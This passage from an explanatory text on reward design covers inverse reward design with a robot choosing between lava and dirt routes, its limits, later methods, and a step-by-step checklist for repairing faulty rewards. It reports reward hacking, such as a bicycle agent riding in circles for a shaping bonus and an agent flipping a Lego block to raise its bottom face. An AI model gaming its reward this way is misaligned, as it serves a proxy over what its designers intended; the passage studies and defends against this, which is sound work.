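| Grass costs nothing, lava costs 10 | 12% | 5% |
| Grass costs nothing, lava costs nothing | 12% | 5% |

The robot is now about 89% sure that grass is bad. It still puts the probability that lava is bad at 50%, because there was no lava in training and Alice had no reason to mention it. If the robot can later reach the target in two steps across one lava square or in five steps on dirt, the lava route has an expected return of −2 − 0.5 × 10 = −7, against −5 for the dirt route, so it takes the dirt route.

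This result depends on the starting probabilities. If the robot had initially assigned only a 10% probability to lava being harmful, the lava route would have looked better, with an expected return of −3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. The lava route could have a return as low as −12, so a cautious robot would still avoid it. In their simulations, this approach did much better than taking the written reward literally. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, leading the robot to a target that both recognised.

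Computing Z is hard because it requires working out the behaviour that every possible written reward would produce. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the behaviour from the written reward as a set of expert demonstrations, and β sets the number of demonstrations.

The method can fail if the written reward does not work even in training. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles in the environment they had designed the bonus for. A program that assumed the bonus worked there would infer from the circling that they wanted circles. The program's candidate rewards must also include the true one or something close to it. A very cautious robot may also avoid all unfamiliar ground, even when it is harmless.

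Later work looks for more evidence or relaxes the assumptions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. If Alice also wrote a reward for a place with lava, that reward would settle the question her first one left open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about training behaviour and requires only that a program can start with probabilities over the possible true rewards and approximately update them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown, but its written reward depends on the environment only through the true reward, which leaves out the clue that inverse reward design relies on.

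Singha uses a more direct method, which gives the reward less influence where value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. In simulations with simulated human raters, it reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that errors in the reward are largest where uncertainty is high, so it would offer little protection against a fault that every estimate and rater misses. In the Lego task, for example, there is no uncertainty about the height of the block's bottom face, and flipping the block reliably raises it.

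### Choosing a repair

A designer who has found bad behaviour can work through these steps:

1. Score a good demonstration on the training reward. If it beats the agent, work on the training before changing the reward.
2. If the agent scores higher than the demonstration, compare the two on the original reward. If the demonstration wins there, the shaping is at fault. Remove any term that was only meant to speed up learning. If the agent then learns too slowly, try a potential, and after that fading or an adaptive weight.
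3. If the original reward also prefers the bad behaviour, ask the people affected what is missing. If they can name it and someone can measure it, add a constraint with an agreed limit.
4. If they can't name it, collect rankings or write separate rewards for different environments, and have the agent act cautiously where the possible rewards disagree.
5. If there is no time to retrain, adjust the trained policy's choices directly, as in the network-defence case, and measure what this costs on the original reward.

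Every repair creates a new reward function, so the designer has to repeat the earlier checks before and after training. At least one check should use a measure that the designer did not use in making the repair, such as the amount of dirt in the cleaning robot's bin.
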